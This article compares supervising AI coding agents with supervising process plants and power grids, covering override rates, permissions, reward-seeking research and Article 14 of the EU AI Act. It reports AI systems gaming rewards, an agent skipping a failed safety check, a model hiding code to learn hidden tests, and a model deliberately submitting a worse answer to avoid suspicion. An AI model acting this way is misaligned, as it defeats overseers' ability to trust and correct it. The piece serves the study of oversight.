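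Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This recommendation is consistent with its experiment only if people are much more careful when they review a few important requests than when they review hundreds of minor ones. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, which is some evidence that they are, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

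### Training an agent on users' reactions

Some companies also train their agents on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, the code editor company, does this with its agent Composer. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied replies 3.13 per cent less common. Cursor does not give sample sizes or margins of error.

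Composer twice learned to exploit Cursor's reward calculation. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer began issuing invalid commands to avoid the penalty on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

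Composer's behaviour is a reason to check whether an agent's questions are useful, even though an agent that asks more of them would normally seem easier to supervise. Anthropic counts such questions as a form of oversight, and reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt to game the reward works like a bug report. But an attempt helps in this way only if somebody notices it, and a user who accepts a faulty edit without reading it rewards the agent for the mistake.

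*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training can teach a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that seeks high scores behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed.

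They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The measure is

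gap = share of promises broken when the grader rewards completion − share broken when the grader rewards honesty

The gap was 16 percentage points (40 − 24) for an early version of the model and 78 points (87 − 9) for a version from late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Later versions also sided more with the grader, on average, on harmless matters of coding style, such as the type of quotation mark, though the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The preference changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left the grader out.

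Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, trained respectively to please the grader, users and leadership. It identified the right target for two of them, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe a product OpenAI released. The experiment also changed the models' beliefs about an automated grader, not about a person with a stop button. However, where a company turns users' reactions into rewards, the users are in effect part of the grader.

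### Where the comparison with plants and grids holds

Lessons from plants and grids depend on conditions that engineers there often take for granted. The table gives a rough judgement on each.

| Condition | Process plants | Power grids | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe state | Usually | Not for the whole grid | Depends on the task |
| Time to react | Often | Only in the slower layers | Yes, if the agent waits |
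| Independent measurements | Usually | Usually | Only if someone provides them |
| Protection separate from the controller | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Reversible actions | Some | Some | Most, with serious exceptions |
| Expert supervisor | Yes | Yes | Varies widely |
| Stable software | Mostly | Mostly | Often not |
| Automation that does not model its supervisor | Yes, if conventional | Yes, if conventional | No |

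Plant designers usually choose a safe state in advance. In the tank example, an independent switch closes the inlet and the level stops rising. A grid as a whole has no such state, because switching it off causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. Stopping an AI agent is safe if it is editing a copy of some code. If it is halfway through converting a customer database to a new format, stopping may leave the records unusable, so somebody has to work out beforehand how to reverse the conversion.

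Operators may have hours to deal with a filling tank, but nobody could have reacted by hand to the last 38 seconds of the Iberian blackout. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) therefore leaves millisecond balancing to automation and requires human approval for steps such as restoring service. An AI agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can stop it, but unlike a chemical reaction, it can wait for approval, so its designers can decide how much time a supervisor gets. Without such a pause, the supervisor may not be present when the agent acts, because some turns are long. By January 2026, one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes.

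A second gauge can reveal that a plant's level gauge is wrong, and grid operators can compare thousands of measurements. But the user of an agent often has only the agent's own account of its work. Software tests provide an independent check if the agent can't tamper with them. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. Anthropic's classifier avoids relying on the agent's account by reading only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a file or job or made it up.

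Auto mode's classifier is separate from the agent, much as interlocks and relays are separate from ordinary controllers. But it is also a language model from the same company, so it may share some of the agent's weaknesses. An agent may also be able to switch off its protection. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a software release failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. At Bayer, people bypassed the interlocks, whereas here the controller itself tried to bypass the check. A sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent can't leave, is closer to an interlock because it doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that covers such non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

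An operator can reverse a setpoint change but can't recover vinyl chloride that has escaped. On a grid, operators can replace a dispatch instruction five minutes later, while a power station that shuts down by mistake may take hours to return. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a long task contains many actions. If each of 100 actions had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one would be

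1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

In reality, irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain tasks, so many long tasks will have none and some will have several.

Plant and grid operators train for their jobs and often supervise the same equipment for years. Users of AI agents range from senior engineers to people who have never programmed, and even an expert may be supervising work on unfamiliar code. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Users who can't judge a command themselves have little to go on except the agent's explanation.

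A plant may run the same controller for years. Engineers could learn from California's manual orders under two procedures because they could compare the weeks before and after a single dated change. If Cursor released a new Composer every five hours, a week would include about 33 versions. A user's trust and any record of overrides would then mostly relate to versions no longer in use. Recording the version with each override would at least let engineers sort the overrides by version.

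Ordinary control loops and dispatch software have no information about what their operators will notice or punish. British battery owners anticipate the control room's decisions, as the repeated payments at network bottlenecks show, but they are people responding to a market. With AI agents, the automation itself can anticipate how its supervisors will react. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

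Designers can supply several of the missing conditions by adding pauses, sandboxes, backups and independent tests. Keeping an agent from taking its supervisor into account is much harder. In a refinery, a fall in overrides after a repair suggests that the controller now works better, though operators may also have stopped paying attention. With an agent, fewer overrides may also mean that the agent has learned which faults its supervisor overlooks.

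### Adapting the practices

Recording why users override an agent helps in the same way as it did in California, where specific codes led engineers to missing constraints. If users keep interrupting to supply the same technical fact, the company can put that fact in a file that the agent reads at the start. A compulsory form would be a mistake because it would discourage the refusals it is meant to document. If approving takes one second and explaining a refusal takes twenty, the form raises the effort of overriding (k in the earlier decision rule). Users often give their reason anyway in the message that tells the agent what to do instead, so it is better to classify these messages afterwards and ask a sample of users whether the classification is right.

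A standing permission for an AI agent is like a key left in a bypass switch. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Plants limit how many hours a bypass may last, but time limits in hours suit agents poorly, because an agent that acts every five seconds takes 5,760 actions in eight hours. A permission could instead expire at the end of a task.

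Each time a permission expires, the agent has to request it again, and people who see many requests read them less carefully. Expiry is worth the extra requests for broad permissions, but not for a rule that lets the agent run a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules until the user leaves it, and uses the classifier for protection instead.

Repeated overrides are a reason to look for a fault somewhere in the system, though not necessarily in the part that was overridden. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False blocks are not independent, because an agent that retries a similar action will probably be blocked for the same reason. Three in a row are therefore more likely than the one in 16 million (0.004³) that a 0.4% false-block rate would give if they were independent. Three blocks may mean that the agent is persisting with something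 dangerous or that the rule does not suit the task. Loosening the rule would solve the second problem, but in the first case it would remove necessary protection. Users also differ, so a change that stops one team from overriding the system may lead another team to start.

Only one of these practices, reviewing actions that nobody overrode, can reveal what supervisors miss. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from actions that employees had refused or that somebody flagged later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from that test, so the classifier's true miss rate could be higher than 17 per cent.

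Reviewing random samples of approved actions takes a lot of work. If one approved action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer has to examine about 3,000 random actions for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous one. A reviewer as inattentive as the paid testers would recognise only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous actions, and so would have to examine about 22,000 for the same chance of catching one. Companies can reduce the work by concentrating on irreversible actions and keeping a small random sample to catch unexpected problems. Privacy also limits what they can review. Anthropic says it could not manually inspect the data behind its February study, and its review of flagged sessions used only accounts that had agreed to such use. Companies can measure supervisors' attention without reading private work by planting harmless test requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment,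 but they should tell staff that they do this.

A low override rate makes a bad target because a company can reach it without improving the agent. Cursor reported that a new version of Tab, its model for suggesting code, made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed:

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

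Users probably benefited, since they had fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss. The same reward could also favour a model that stays silent on difficult tasks, much as Composer avoided risky edits.

The intervention rate is still useful because it is quick and easy to collect. Interruptions take up users' time, and a sudden rise may be the earliest sign of a bad release. The rate is most useful alongside a measure of results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of improvement than the fall alone, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Companies should monitor the rate but not train agents to lower it or reward supervisors for lowering it.

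### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page explains that oversight should be proportional to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
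- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities placed a heavier burden on companies than expected. *Article 113* now sets a starting date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act. According to the National Law Review, this is a sixteen-month delay and covers critical infrastructure. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

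The amendment also narrowed the range of systems that Article 14 will cover. In infrastructure, the high-risk class consists of AI used as a "safety component", for example in supplying electricity, gas or water. The amended definition excludes systems intended only to optimise performance or automate a task. It would presumably cover a learned controller designed to prevent dangerous overloads, but not one designed only to save energy. The provider defines the intended purpose, but an optimiser excluded on that basis can still create a hazard if its model lacks a limit that operators know about. Most coding agents would also fall outside Article 14 unless a company uses them for one of the listed purposes.

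The amendment takes industrial machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including those on human oversight, into the separate rules for machinery.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's experiment supports this concern, since the testers became less careful as the requests accumulated. An employer can undermine a well-designed approval screen by giving one person hundreds of requests to review each day.

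Some AI systems are also harder to stop safely than others. A provider can stop one that advises grid operators and leave the existing controls running. But stopping one that dispatches power stations directly is safe only if conventional software or trained staff can take over immediately.
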